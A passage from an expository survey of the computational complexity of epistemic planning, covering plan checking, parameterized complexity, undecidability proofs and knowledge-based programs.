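Such a formula describes something like a game in which two players take turns. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, so the proof didn't settle whether plans are hard to check. Bolander and colleagues settled it by moving the quantifiers from the actions into the goal. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) independently removed the choice operator too, but in a different way.

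The difference between these two proofs matters because one might object that the first relies on a very odd agent. At the actual world, $a$ doesn't consider the actual world possible, and at the end of the chain $a$ considers nothing possible, like Wellington after Blücher's reply. This is neither knowledge nor belief as usually idealised, so one might suspect that plans are hard to check only when they involve such agents.

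The suspicion has some basis, because the operators of a single agent with ideal knowledge could not imitate a row of alternating quantifiers. In an S5 model, all the worlds that $a$ considers possible are also linked to each other, so $K_a \hat K_a \varphi$ is equivalent to $\hat K_a \varphi$, and $\hat K_a K_a \varphi$ is equivalent to $K_a \varphi$. In a string of $a$'s operators, only the innermost one affects the meaning.

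Van de Pol and colleagues got around this by adding an agent $i$ for each variable $x_i$ (with $i = 1, \dots, m$) alongside agent $a$, since operators that belong to different agents don't collapse. Their construction uses only S5 models and a single fact, $y$. A group of worlds that $a$ cannot tell apart represents a truth assignment. The group contains a starting world and one marker world for each true variable. At the marker for $x_i$, agent $i$ considers possible a world where $y$ is true, so "$x_i$ is true" becomes $\hat K_a \hat K_i\, y$.

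The initial state has one group, with all the markers present. The action for $x_i$ has two events, which only agent $i$ cannot tell apart. One event changes nothing, and the other has a precondition that removes the markers for $x_i$. After $m$ actions, each of the $2^m$ assignments has a group, and agent $i$'s uncertainty links the groups that differ in $x_i$. The quantifiers $\forall x_i$ and $\exists x_i$ then become $K_i$ and $\hat K_i$.

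An example is $\exists x_1 \forall x_2\,(x_1 \vee x_2)$, where $\vee$ means "or". This formula is true because we can choose to make $x_1$ true. After the two actions there are four groups. Agent 1 considers possible a group in which $x_1$ is true, and $x_1$ is still true in every group that agent 2 considers possible from there. If both quantifiers were $\forall$, the goal would fail, because the group in which neither variable is true is reachable.

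This answers the objection but needs $m+1$ agents for $m$ variables. Plans that depend on what thirty different people know about each other are rare, which raises the question of how few agents are enough.

### How much must one restrict the task?

*On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* shows that two agents are enough to make checking hard. The paper considers only S5 models and varies the number of agents, whether there are several designated worlds or events, and whether actions may change facts.

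| Agents | Designated worlds and events | Postconditions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | no | in P |
| 1 | one | yes | $\Delta_2^p$-hard |
| 1 | several | with or without | PSPACE-complete |
| 2 or more | one or several | with or without | PSPACE-complete |

The easy case is a single agent learning about a world that doesn't change. The checker only has to store the worlds that the agent considers possible, and it can merge those with the same facts. New information can remove worlds from this set but never add any. Testing which worlds remain after each step takes polynomial time.

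Postconditions change this because they can add to the agent's uncertainty. If somebody tosses $n$ coins out of the agent's sight, the agent considers $2^n$ outcomes possible. The hardness proof likewise starts with $n$ actions that each set one variable without the agent seeing its value. Another $n$ actions then go through the variables in order. Their preconditions test whether the agent still considers a world possible where a certain propositional formula and the current variable are both true. If so, the action makes that variable true in all the worlds that represent assignments. Otherwise, it makes the variable false in those worlds. The only assignment left at the end is the last one in dictionary order (with "false" before "true") that satisfies the formula. The goal is only that the agent considers it possible that the last variable is true, so its modal depth is 1.

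The class $\Delta_2^p$ contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can test in one step whether any given propositional formula is satisfiable. It includes all of NP and lies inside PSPACE. The paper gives no matching upper bound for this case, so this case could be harder than the table indicates.

The hardness proof for the third row doesn't cover a fixed plan that has to work in all cases, because it alternates between "after every designated event" and "after some designated event", much like Aucher and Schwarzentruber's proof. Without postconditions, such a plan is easier to check. If only the initial state has several designated worlds, one can run the polynomial algorithm once for each of them. If the actions also have several designated events, the number of combinations can be exponential, but a failure still has a short proof. The proof names one designated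 world, and one designated event for each step, for which some step is impossible or the goal is false at the end. The polynomial algorithm can check this quickly. So approving such a plan may be hard, but a critic who has found a flaw can easily demonstrate it.

The fourth row does apply to fixed sequences, even with one designated world, one designated event per action and no postconditions. Its proof needs only two agents because operators that alternate between $a$ and $b$ don't collapse in S5 models. The proof represents the variable $x_j$ by a chain of worlds whose links alternate between $b$ and $a$, with $j$ determining the chain's length. Links in a model with equivalence relations can also be followed backwards, so evaluating the goal could otherwise return to a variable that is already settled. A second family of chains prevents this by counting the variables settled so far. Three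 facts are enough to mark where the chains begin and end, however many variables the formula has.

The actions in this proof have five events each and don't correspond to anything familiar, but the paper also shows that three semi-private announcements can replace each action. Checking a plan is therefore PSPACE-hard even if there are only two agents and three facts and every step is a semi-private announcement. Unlike the letter about the meeting, these announcements concern what the agents consider possible, and some have a modal depth that grows with the number of variables. The proof doesn't show whether checking is equally hard when the semi-private announcements are of plain facts.

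### Announcements that are easy to check

Plans made up only of public announcements are easy to check. A public announcement has only one event, so an update can remove worlds but never copy them, and no later state has more worlds than the initial one. Each update takes polynomial time, and so does the whole check, even with a long plan, many agents and announcements about what people know. The same is true of public actions that change facts, since they also have a single event.

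Bolander and colleagues found another easy case in actions whose events form a chain, where at each event all the agents consider at most one event possible, and it is the same event for all of them. A lie told to the whole group has this form if everyone takes it for a true announcement. The lie is the first event in the chain, and the true announcement everyone thinks they are hearing is the second. With such actions, each step along the arrows from the actual world leads to the next event in every chain. The number of steps therefore determines the events, and the number of reachable worlds is at most $W$ times the length of the longest chain. This argument fails if an event can lead to two different events, as in the trees of the reduction.

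Private announcements, which the running example uses, are also easy if there are few agents. Suppose we start at the actual world and follow one of $a$'s arrows and then one of $b$'s. At the world we reach, the only announcements that have taken place are those that both $a$ and $b$ heard. In general, which announcements have taken place depends only on whose arrows we followed, not on the order or on how often we followed them. With $k$ agents there are $2^k$ sets of agents, so there are never more than

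$$2^k \cdot W$$

reachable worlds, no matter how many announcements the plan contains. For two agents this is $4W$. (The running example has $W = 2$ and ends with five worlds, within the limit of eight.) With a fixed number of agents, one can therefore check such a plan in polynomial time by discarding unreachable worlds after every step. The count doesn't settle what happens when the number of agents grows with the task, and *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* lists plans made up of private announcements among the cases for future research.

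With two agents, a plan is easy to check if outsiders suspect nothing, but it can be very hard to check if they know that somebody has learned something. An outsider who suspects nothing keeps their earlier beliefs, so the model needs only one copy of them. But if an outsider sees that somebody has learned one of two things, they have to consider both, and after the next such announcement there may be four combinations to consider.

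### Which features have to stay small?

Real tasks rarely fit a neat category such as "public announcements only". It's more common that some features are small, for example because the plan involves three people or the goal is short. Parameterized complexity studies whether this helps. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for certain features if some algorithm solves it in time

$$f(k) \cdot p(n),$$

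where $k$ measures those features, $n$ is the size of the input and $p$ is a polynomial. The function $f$ may grow very fast, but it depends only on $k$. If the features stay small, a large input does no great harm.

Van de Pol and colleagues considered seven features: the number of agents, the size of the largest precondition, the largest number of events in an action, the size of the goal, its modal depth, the number of facts, and the number of actions in the plan. They allowed postconditions and several designated worlds, and assumed the agents can carry out the given actions.

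| Features that stay small | Features that may grow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| events per action, actions in the plan | all others | tractable |
| agents, preconditions, events per action, goal size, depth | facts, actions in the plan | NP-hard at fixed values |
| preconditions, events per action, goal size, depth, facts | agents, actions in the plan | NP-hard at fixed values |
| agents, events per action, goal size, depth, facts | preconditions, actions in the plan | NP-hard at fixed values |
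| agents, preconditions, goal size, depth, actions in the plan | events per action, facts | W[1]-hard |
| preconditions, depth, facts, actions in the plan | agents, events per action, goal size | W[1]-hard |
| agents, goal size, depth, facts, actions in the plan | preconditions, events per action | W[1]-hard |

"NP-hard at fixed values" means that the problem remains NP-hard even when every feature in the left-hand column has a constant limit. W[1]-hardness is the standard evidence that no algorithm of the form above exists, although there may be a polynomial algorithm for each fixed value of the features. A hardness result also applies to every subset of the features in its row, because removing a limit can't make the problem easier.

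The direct method from the previous section gives the tractable case, because $u$ actions with at most $e$ events each make the state at most $e^u$ times as large. For ten actions, this factor is 1,024 with two events each and nearly ten million with five. If plans are limited to a fixed length, say five steps, then $e^5$ is polynomial in $e$ and checking is in P. But the W[1]-hard rows suggest that the exponent must grow with the limit.

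A plan can be hard to check even when its goal is short and shallow. In the second row of the table, the plan first has one action per variable of a propositional formula, which together create a world for every truth assignment. It then has one action per clause, to record in a single extra fact whether the assignment has satisfied all the clauses so far. The goal is only that a world with that fact is possible. Because the actions encode the formula, the problem is NP-hard even for a goal of modal depth 1.

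Seven features can be combined in 128 ways. Van de Pol and colleagues left 14 of these combinations open. Each of the 14 includes either the group of agents, preconditions and facts, or the group of preconditions, goal size, facts and the number of actions. Bolander and Lequen (2022), in *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates*, showed that two of the 14 are tractable and the other 12 are intractable. So only a few tractable cases don't limit both the number of actions and their size.

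### A long plan that stays small

These hardness results are all about the worst inputs of each size. They rule out a fast method that works for every plan (assuming, as usual, that the complexity classes differ), but they don't imply that a typical plan is hard to check. The hard plans in the proofs encode logic problems and wouldn't come up in an ordinary task such as getting a message to a colleague.

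Bolander and Lequen give an example of a long plan that is easy to check. Two generals, $i$ and $j$, have to attack at the same time and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. This resembles the Waterloo example, except that the sender knows the message may not have arrived. General $i$ decides to attack at dawn and sends word, $j$ confirms, $i$ confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each delivery is an action with two events, one in which the messenger arrives and one in which the enemy catches him. Since the initial state has two worlds, the general bound on the number of worlds after $n$ deliveries is $2 \cdot 2^n$.

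The actual number of worlds is $n + 2$. The messenger can deliver the next message only if he arrived with the last one, and he did so only in the actual world. So the "arrives" event adds one world, and the "caught" event keeps one copy of each old world. After twenty deliveries there are 22 worlds, whereas the general bound is 2,097,152. The check remains easy even though each message adds a level to the generals' knowledge about each other, up to twenty levels of "$i$ knows that $j$ knows that $i$ knows ...".

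Neither the length of the plan nor the depth of the reasoning would have predicted this. One can test whether a particular plan is hard for the direct method by running it, contracting the state after each update, and measuring how fast the number of worlds grows.

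## Is checking a plan easier than finding one?

Anyone who can check plans can also search for them by checking the empty plan, then every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on until one works. Bolander and Andersen point out that this search eventually finds a plan if one exists. If none exists, the search runs forever unless it has another rule for stopping.

In classical planning, the number of states limits the length of a shortest plan. With $m$ facts there are at most $2^m$ states, and a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it has fewer than $2^m$ steps. If a search has tried all plans up to that length and none works, no plan exists. The same reasoning works for a single agent with ideal knowledge who is unsure about the facts, because the number of states is larger but still finite.

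With several agents, the number of states can be infinite. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning*, model the two generals with only two actions, sending the messenger from the first general to the second and sending him back. Every delivery adds a world to the state and a level to the generals' knowledge about each other, so these two actions produce infinitely many states, and a search never runs out of new ones.

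### How a state can store a computer's memory

Growing states alone don't make plan existence undecidable, since an algorithm can decide it for tasks like the generals'. Decidability also depends on whether later actions can react to what a large state contains. Bolander and Andersen's 2011 undecidability proof uses both growing states and actions that react to their contents. It starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve correctly for every program.

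Bolander and Andersen represent the program as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. An epistemic state encodes the machine's current configuration, the actions carry out the steps of its computation, and the goal is reached when the machine halts. A plan exists exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decides whether a plan exists would also solve the halting problem.

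Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber gave a simpler proof in *Small Undecidable Problems in Epistemic Planning* (2018), which *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* summarises. They use a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each contain a symbol. All cells change at once, and each cell's new symbol depends on its old symbol and its two neighbours' symbols. Each world represents a cell. Agent $a$ can't tell the cell from one of its neighbours, and agent $b$ can't tell it from the other, so an action can refer to the neighbours' symbols through what the agents consider possible. One action updates all the cells and adds two worlds at each end so that the row never becomes too short. Two other actions shift the row left or right, which can bring the pattern that marks a finished computation to the actual world.

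This proof needs only three actions, six facts and two agents with ideal knowledge. The actions and the goal are the same for every computation, and only the initial state varies.

All these actions change facts, but *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (Aucher and Bolander, 2013) shows that whether a plan exists is still undecidable when actions only inform people. The proof uses a two-counter machine, whose memory consists of two numbers and its current place in the program. Each line of the program can add one to a number, jump to another line, or test whether a number is zero and subtract one if it is not. The halting problem is undecidable for these machines too. The length of a chain of worlds can represent a number, and an action can lengthen or shorten the chain without changing any facts.

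Aucher and Bolander put no limit on the modal depth of the preconditions. Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber lowered the depth to 2, with a single agent, in *On the Impact of Modal Depth in Epistemic Planning* (2016). In their version, the state has one world for each line of the program, and only the world for the machine's current line has an arrow leading out of it. To add one to a number, the action makes the number's chain one world longer by pairing one of its worlds with two events instead of one. The action also moves the outgoing arrow to the next line's world.

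These results left one case open as of 2020, in which preconditions have a modal depth of at most 1 and there is no factual change.

### Matching strings by planning

Achilleos settled this case in April 2026. The proof uses Post's Correspondence Problem, an undecidable problem about strings, rather than simulating a machine, because an action without factual change can't overwrite a symbol and a precondition of depth 1 can't refer to anything more than one step away.

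An instance of this problem is a finite set of blocks, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another at the bottom. The question is whether one can lay blocks in a row so that the whole top string equals the whole bottom string. One can use each block as often as one likes. For example, take these two blocks:

| Block | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 01 |
| B | 10 | 0 |

Block A followed by block B gives 010 on both the top and the bottom, so it is a match. In the opposite order, the top is 100 and the bottom is 001.

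Achilleos turns any set of blocks into a planning task that has a plan exactly when the blocks have a match. The simplest version has one agent and no conditions on the arrows. Two paths of worlds start at the actual world, one for the top string and one for the bottom string, with a world for each symbol. At the end of each path there is a loop, which consists of a 0-world and a 1-world that lead to themselves and to each other. There are three kinds of action:

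- For each block, an action adds the block's symbols to the ends of the two paths, in front of the loops.
- One action removes the loops, after which no more blocks can follow. It is applicable only if the row contains at least one block.
- For each symbol, an action deletes that symbol from the ends of both paths.

The goal is that both paths are empty. In the example, the following plan reaches it.

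| Action | Top path | Bottom path |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | loop | loop |
| add A | 0, loop | 0, 1, loop |
| add B | 0, 1, 0, loop | 0, 1, 0, loop |
| remove loops | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| delete 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| delete 1 | 0 | 0 |
| delete 0 | empty | empty |

Adding a block works because the product update can copy worlds. The 0-world in a loop satisfies the preconditions of the event that preserves the loop and of every event that stands for a 0 in the new block. The update copies the world once for each of these events, so a loop can supply any number of symbols.

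The construction also has to rule out unintended plans, such as those that add blocks after the deletions have begun or delete a symbol from only one path. It does this using a property of actions that don't change facts. After such actions, an agent that knew a propositional formula at some world still knows it at every copy of that world, because the worlds it considers possible there are copies of worlds it considered possible before, and copies have the same facts.

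A possibility that the agent has ruled out can therefore never return. At the start, the agent considers a certain marker world possible at the actual world, and adding a block requires this marker. The action that removes the loops also removes the marker, so the plan can't add more blocks afterwards.

A second marker records that nothing has gone wrong. Every symbol's world and the two worlds where the paths begin have arrows to it. If the plan deletes a 0 while one path ends in 1 or is already empty, the last world on that path stays but loses its arrow to the marker. The goal requires this arrow, so the plan can no longer succeed. For example, if we add B before A, the paths end in 0 and 1, and deleting either symbol makes the plan fail.

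All these tests are local. For example, a symbol is the last on its path if the agent considers no further symbol possible from it, and a formula of depth 1 can express this. If a match has $k$ blocks and $\ell$ symbols, the plan has $k + 1 + \ell$ steps, which is six in the example.

With ideal knowledge, one agent's arrows would link every world on the path to every other, and the order of the symbols would be lost. Achilleos therefore alternates the arrows of two agents along the path and puts a separator world after each symbol. The plan must also delete the separators, so the example takes nine steps instead of six. The result therefore holds for two or more agents even if they have ideal knowledge.

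The paper is a preprint. It is formatted for a conference proceedings series, but its publication identifier is still a placeholder, and nothing in it indicates that it has passed peer review. If the proof turned out to be wrong, the case of depth 1 without factual change would be open again. The undecidability results for depth 1 with factual change and for depth 2 without factual change are older and don't depend on this proof.

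### A single agent

For a single agent, the answer depends on whether the agent has negative introspection, meaning that whenever it does not know something, it knows that it does not. An agent with ideal knowledge has this property. Achilleos shows that plan existence is decidable for a single agent with negative introspection, again when preconditions have depth at most 1 and actions do not change facts.

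Suppose a single agent has ideal knowledge. As in the easy case of checking, if we merge worlds with the same facts, an action can change the state only by removing worlds. A planner can leave out every step that removes nothing, so a shortest plan has at most as many steps as the initial state has worlds. A plan this short is quick to check, so deciding whether a plan exists is in NP.

It is also NP-hard. The proof encodes a propositional formula as a planning problem. The initial state has one extra world for each variable, and each variable has an action that removes its world. The goal is the formula with each variable replaced by "the agent considers this variable's world possible". Choosing which actions to take therefore sets the truth value of each variable.

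Without negative introspection, plan existence is undecidable even for one agent. Achilleos gives a full proof for the case where the arrows satisfy no conditions. The paper also claims the result for agents whose arrows are reflexive and symmetric, and for agents whose arrows are reflexive and transitive. An agent of the second kind never "knows" anything false and knows what it knows, but it may be unaware that it does not know something. The paper only sketches the proofs for these two kinds. It describes the states and the actions that add blocks, then states that the rest of the proof goes as before.

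### Why preconditions about facts are easier

Plan existence becomes decidable, even with many agents, if all preconditions and postconditions are propositional, meaning that they are only about facts. If the actions also change no facts, they can take place in any order, so whether a plan works depends only on how often it uses each action.

Beyond a certain point, repeating an action makes no difference. In the running example, telling $a$ twice in private that $p$ has the same effect as telling $a$ once, because performing $\alpha_1$ twice is equivalent to performing an action bisimilar to $\alpha_1$. In general, if an action has $m$ events and the goal has modal depth $d$, no plan needs to use the action more than $m^d$ times, so the planner only has to try a finite number of combinations.

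In 2015, Bolander and colleagues replaced $m^d$ with a better limit, the number of paths of $d$ steps along the action's arrows that start at the actual event, plus any shorter paths that cannot continue. For $\alpha_1$ and a goal of depth 2, there are three such paths, $e\,e\,e$, $e\,e\,f$ and $e\,f\,f$, whereas $m^d$ is 4. Only one use is actually needed. The difference between the two limits is larger for actions with a simple shape.

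If an action has a single event or its events form a chain, there is only one path, so no plan needs to use the action twice. Finding a plan then means choosing a subset of the available actions, and since such a plan is quick to check, the problem is in NP. If the events form a tree, there are at most as many paths as leaves, so the plan is short enough to write down in polynomial memory.

For other shapes, the limit can grow exponentially with the depth of the goal. With $m = 5$ events and a goal of depth $d = 3$, $m^d$ is already 125. Bolander and colleagues therefore only placed the general problem in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. A year later, Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber showed that it is PSPACE-complete. Their algorithm guesses how many times to use each action, writes these numbers in binary, and checks the plan in this compressed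 form without writing it out. Each number takes only about $d \log_2 m$ binary digits.

If actions change facts, the order of the actions matters and this argument fails. Yu, Wen and Liu (2013) proved that the problem is still decidable. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* presents a different proof by Aucher, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014). Their proof uses finite automata, which are machines that read a sequence of symbols and have a fixed number of internal states.

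A world in a later epistemic state is an initial world followed by a list of events. Whether the next event can happen there depends only on which facts are currently true. There are finitely many combinations of facts, so a finite automaton can track which one holds as it reads the list. Another automaton can read two such lists side by side and determine whether an agent considers one world possible from the other. From these, one can build an automaton that accepts exactly the plans that reach the goal. A plan exists if this automaton accepts anything, and one can use it to find a shortest plan.

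The method can be very slow. Bolander and colleagues cite a bound from Maubert (2014) on its running time: a tower of $d + 1$ exponentials for a goal of depth $d$.

With epistemic preconditions, whether an event can happen at a world also depends on what the agents consider possible there. An automaton would have to store an unbounded amount of information about these other worlds. The same problem arises if the preconditions are propositional but an action's effect on a fact depends on what an agent knows. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* shows how to translate every planning task into an equivalent one of this kind, so plan existence is undecidable for these tasks too.

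Planning can be decidable with each of two kinds of action but undecidable when they are combined. This happens when public announcements of depth 1, such as "Ann knows $p$", are added to actions with propositional preconditions and postconditions. The propositional actions can make the state arbitrarily large, and the announcements can select worlds according to what the agents know there.

If states can't grow, by contrast, epistemic preconditions don't make a plan hard to check. An action is separable if no two of its events can happen at the same world. Each world then has at most one successor, so an update never increases the number of worlds. Public actions are separable, and so is the action in which $b$ watches $a$ open a letter, because the two possible contents, $p$ and $\neg p$, can't both be true at the same world. The messenger's stops at the colleagues' desks aren't separable,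 because when $p$ is true he may either tell a colleague or say nothing.

Plans made up of semi-private announcements are PSPACE-hard to check, according to the earlier result, but plans with separable actions can be checked in polynomial time. So unless P equals PSPACE, the hardness proof must use some announcements whose alternatives can both be true at the same world.

### Checking and finding side by side

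The table compares the two problems. Preconditions are propositional and actions change no facts unless the row says otherwise.

| Available actions | Checking a given plan | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Single events (public announcements of facts) | in P | NP-complete |
| Chains | in P | NP-complete |
| Trees | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any purely epistemic actions | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
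| Any actions, with propositional factual change | PSPACE-complete | decidable and PSPACE-hard |
| Epistemic preconditions, with or without factual change | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Separable, epistemic preconditions | in P | NP-complete |
| Separable, epistemic preconditions, factual change | in P | PSPACE-complete |

In the first two rows and the last two, checking a plan is easier than finding one, assuming the complexity classes differ. This is usual in planning. Classical planning belongs with the last row, since its actions are public and change facts.

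For tree actions, checking a plan and finding one are both PSPACE-complete. The reduction that proves checking PSPACE-hard uses only tree actions, so checking loses its usual advantage of being in an easier complexity class. Finding a plan stays in PSPACE because an algorithm can reuse its memory. It writes down one candidate plan, checks it, erases it and goes on to the next, so it only needs memory for one plan and one check, however many candidates it tries.

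Finding and checking a plan can still differ greatly in practice. A search that tries a million candidates makes a million checks, while a reviewer makes only one. But that one check may be slow, and the planner can't always speed it up by attaching a proof to the plan. If every correct plan had a short proof checkable in polynomial time, plan verification would be in NP, and NP would equal PSPACE.

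Limiting the length of the plan has a similar effect for all kinds of action, including those with epistemic preconditions. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* proves that deciding whether a plan with at most $\beta$ steps exists is PSPACE-complete. (The input gives $\beta$ in unary, so a limit of 50 steps counts as 50 symbols.) In terms of complexity classes, searching through all plans up to a given length is no harder than checking one plan.

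### How long can the shortest plan be?

When actions have epistemic preconditions, an algorithm can check any proposed plan, but no algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists. So there is no computable bound on the length of the shortest plan.

To see this, suppose that there were such a bound. There would then be a program that takes any planning task $T$ and computes a number $B(T)$, such that if $T$ has a plan, it has one with at most $B(T)$ steps. We could then decide plan existence as follows:

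1. Compute $B(T)$.
2. List all sequences of at most $B(T)$ available actions. With $k$ actions, there are $1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{B(T)}$ of them, which is a finite number.
3. Check each sequence. Every check comes to an end, because plan verification is in PSPACE.
4. Answer "yes" if some sequence passes, and "no" otherwise.

The procedure would answer "yes" only after finding a plan, so that answer would be correct. A "no" would also be correct, because if $T$ had any plan, one would be on the list. The procedure would therefore decide whether any given task has a plan, which is impossible, so no program can compute such a bound.

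In particular, for any computable function $f$, such as $f(n) = 2^{2^n}$, infinitely many tasks have a plan but none with at most $f(n)$ steps, where $n$ is the size of the task. If there were only finitely many such tasks, adding a large enough constant to $f$ would give a computable bound for every task that has a plan. The same argument applies to the cellular automaton proof, where the three actions and the goal are fixed, so even there one can't compute a bound on plan length from the initial state.

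Every task that has a plan has a shortest one, but there is no general way to compute in advance how many steps deep one has to search.

"The search found no plan" is therefore a much weaker statement than "no plan exists". If a planner has tried every sequence of up to 20 steps without success, it has proved that no plan that short exists, but there may still be one with 21 steps or a trillion. If the planner ran out of time or limits how deeply it reasons about the agents' knowledge, its failure may not even rule out a short plan. Planners often run out of time, because even ten available actions give 11,111,111,111 sequences of at most ten steps.

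Showing that no plan exists requires an argument that covers plans of every length. For some tasks the search itself provides that argument, as in a puzzle from *DEL-based Epistemic Planning*. Anne has an even number and Bill has an odd one. Both know that the numbers are consecutive and lie between 0 and some limit. They may only say "I know your number" or "I don't know your number", and the goal is for each to know the other's number.

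Suppose the limit is 6, Anne has 2 and Bill has 1. Anne says she doesn't know Bill's number, so Bill learns that she doesn't have 0. He says he now knows her number. He could not know it if he had 3, so Anne concludes that he has 1.

If the limit is 2, there is no plan. Bill must have 1, and Anne has 0 or 2. The only true announcements available are that Anne knows Bill's number and that Bill doesn't know hers. Both are true whether Anne has 0 or 2, so neither changes the state. The search has only one state to examine, and the goal is false in it.

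In the generals' case, the search never ends, but a different argument shows that no plan reaches the goal. Suppose the goal is common knowledge that the first general will attack. After any number of deliveries, a chain of the generals' arrows still leads from the actual world to a world where he has not decided to attack, so the goal is false.

No general method can produce a proof that no plan exists for every task without a plan. This is true even if proofs can be any length, as long as an algorithm can check them. If every task without a plan had such a proof, we could search for a plan and a proof at the same time. One search would always succeed, so we could decide whether any task has a plan, but this problem is undecidable.

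## What must be checked when a plan branches or needs others to cooperate?

All the plans so far have been fixed sequences that a single controller carries out. Whoever writes such a plan makes every decision in advance, so a reviewer only has to work out the sequence's result. Many plans leave some decisions to whoever is acting at the time, so the reviewer must also check whether that agent will know enough to decide.

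### Plans that branch

Bolander's father, who doesn't know which of two post offices has the parcel, can avoid a wasted trip with a conditional plan:

1. Go to the first office and try to pick up the parcel.
2. If you have it, go home and wrap it.
3. If you don't, go to the second office, pick it up there, go home and wrap it.

Andersen, Bolander and Jensen brought conditional plans into epistemic planning in 2012, for the case where only one agent acts. A plan is weak if it reaches the goal in at least one possible course of events, and strong if it reaches the goal in all of them. The plan above is strong if one of the two offices has the parcel. If the father leaves out the third step, the plan is only weak.

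A reviewer can approve a plan as weak by finding one course of events in which it succeeds, but to approve it as strong must show that it succeeds in every possible course of events. A plan with $n$ yes-or-no observations can have $2^n$ of these.

Every branch must lead to the goal, and the agent must be able to tell which branch to take. The father can't follow the plan "if the parcel is at the first office, go to the first office; otherwise go to the second", because he is at home and doesn't know where the parcel is. An outside observer who does know would find that the plan works in both cases, and with fewer steps than the plan above.

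*Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) sets two conditions that exclude such plans. An agent must know that the action the plan prescribes is applicable, and the plan must prescribe the same action in any two situations the agent can't tell apart (uniformity). So at each branching point, the reviewer has to look at all the worlds the acting agent considers possible, not just the actual one.

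One way to satisfy uniformity is to make every test a test of the agent's own knowledge, because an agent with ideal knowledge can always answer the question "do I know $p$?". But the second branch of such a test has to work both when the agent knows that $p$ is false and when it doesn't know whether $p$ is true. For example, a messenger that follows the rule "if I know that the meeting is off, tell $a$ that it is off; otherwise tell $a$ that it is on" will say the meeting is on even when it has no idea whether it is.

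### Programs that test what the agent knows

A knowledge-based program is a plan built from actions, sequences, "if ... then ... else" branches and "while" loops, in which every condition is about what the agent knows. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi introduced these programs in their book *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995), with distributed computing in mind.

Lang and Zanuttini (2013), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, give an example with a machine that has three components. For each component in turn, the program is:

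- if you don't know whether it works, test it;
- if you know that it doesn't work, repair it.

Suppose the agent knows at the start that component 1 works only if components 2 and 3 both work, and that at least one of those two is broken. Then component 1 must be broken, so the agent repairs it without testing it. The rest of the plan depends on the test results.

| State of components 2 and 3 | What the agent does |
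|---|---|
| 2 works | repair 1, test 2, repair 3 |
| 2 is broken, 3 works | repair 1, test 2, repair 2, test 3 |
| both are broken | repair 1, test 2, repair 2, test 3, repair 3 |

In the first row, the agent doesn't need to test component 3, because it knows that at least one of the two was broken. In all three cases it ends up knowing that everything works, so the program is a strong plan. The same short program also works for any other initial knowledge about the components.

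Knowledge-based programs can be exponentially shorter than plans that spell out a reaction to every observation, under a standard assumption from complexity theory. Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains*, illustrate this with the computer game Minesweeper, where the program keeps clicking on every square that the player knows has no mine. This takes one line per square, but the player has to work out what it knows before each move. Zanuttini and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can choose the next action if it can call a solver for propositional formulas a logarithmic number of times.

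The reviewer's task is also hard. Lang and Zanuttini proved in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (2012), an earlier paper with the same main title, that checking a program without loops is complete for the class $\Pi_2^p$. This class contains the problems of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that ...", where $x$ and $y$ are short and the rest is quick to test. It includes NP and lies inside PSPACE.

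Their hardness proof is short. Take a formula

$$\forall x_1 \dots x_p\, \exists y_1 \dots y_q\; \varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is propositional. The agent starts out knowing nothing, the plan is to test $x_1$, then $x_2$, and so on up to $x_p$, and the goal is that the agent still considers $\varphi$ possible. After the tests, the agent knows the values of all the $x$'s and nothing about the $y$'s, so it considers $\varphi$ possible exactly if some values of the $y$'s make it true. The tests can have any combination of results. The plan is therefore strong exactly if the quantified formula is true.

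This plan has no "if" and only one agent, who changes nothing. Checking such a plan was easier in the earlier results because their input lists every world. Lang and Zanuttini instead describe the initial situation by a formula, and a short formula with $n$ facts can stand for $2^n$ worlds. Even checking whether the agent knows something then requires solving a satisfiability problem.

According to Lang and Zanuttini, checking a plan that has no loops and branches only on observations is in coNP, the class of problems where every "no" has a short proof. This applies if the goal is to bring about a fact or to learn something, but it can't apply to goals of ignorance like the one in their hardness proof. A critic can refute such a plan by naming the initial facts and the outcome of each action. With a knowledge-based program, replaying the failure also requires working out what the agent knew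 at every test.

Loops make the check far harder. Lang and Zanuttini proved that checking programs with loops is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is provably larger than PSPACE, so no procedure with polynomial memory can check all such programs.

The reason is that a short program can run for an enormous time. Lang and Zanuttini construct one that uses the agent's uncertainty as a counter. With $n$ facts there are $2^n$ possible states, which gives $2^{2^n} - 1$ non-empty sets of states that the agent might consider possible. In each round, the program adds one state to the current set or removes one, in an order that visits every set exactly once. For $n = 6$, the program needs 25 facts, including auxiliary ones, and runs for more than 18 quintillion rounds before it stops. If the number of steps has a polynomial limit, a checker can simulate the program. A reviewer who requires a modest limit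 on every loop therefore avoids the most extreme running times.

The 2013 paper also covers the search for a program of limited size. If loops are allowed, deciding whether such a program exists is also EXPSPACE-complete. Without loops, the problem is $\Sigma_3^p$-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than checking a given program, because it adds a quantifier ("there is a program such that for every ... there is ...").

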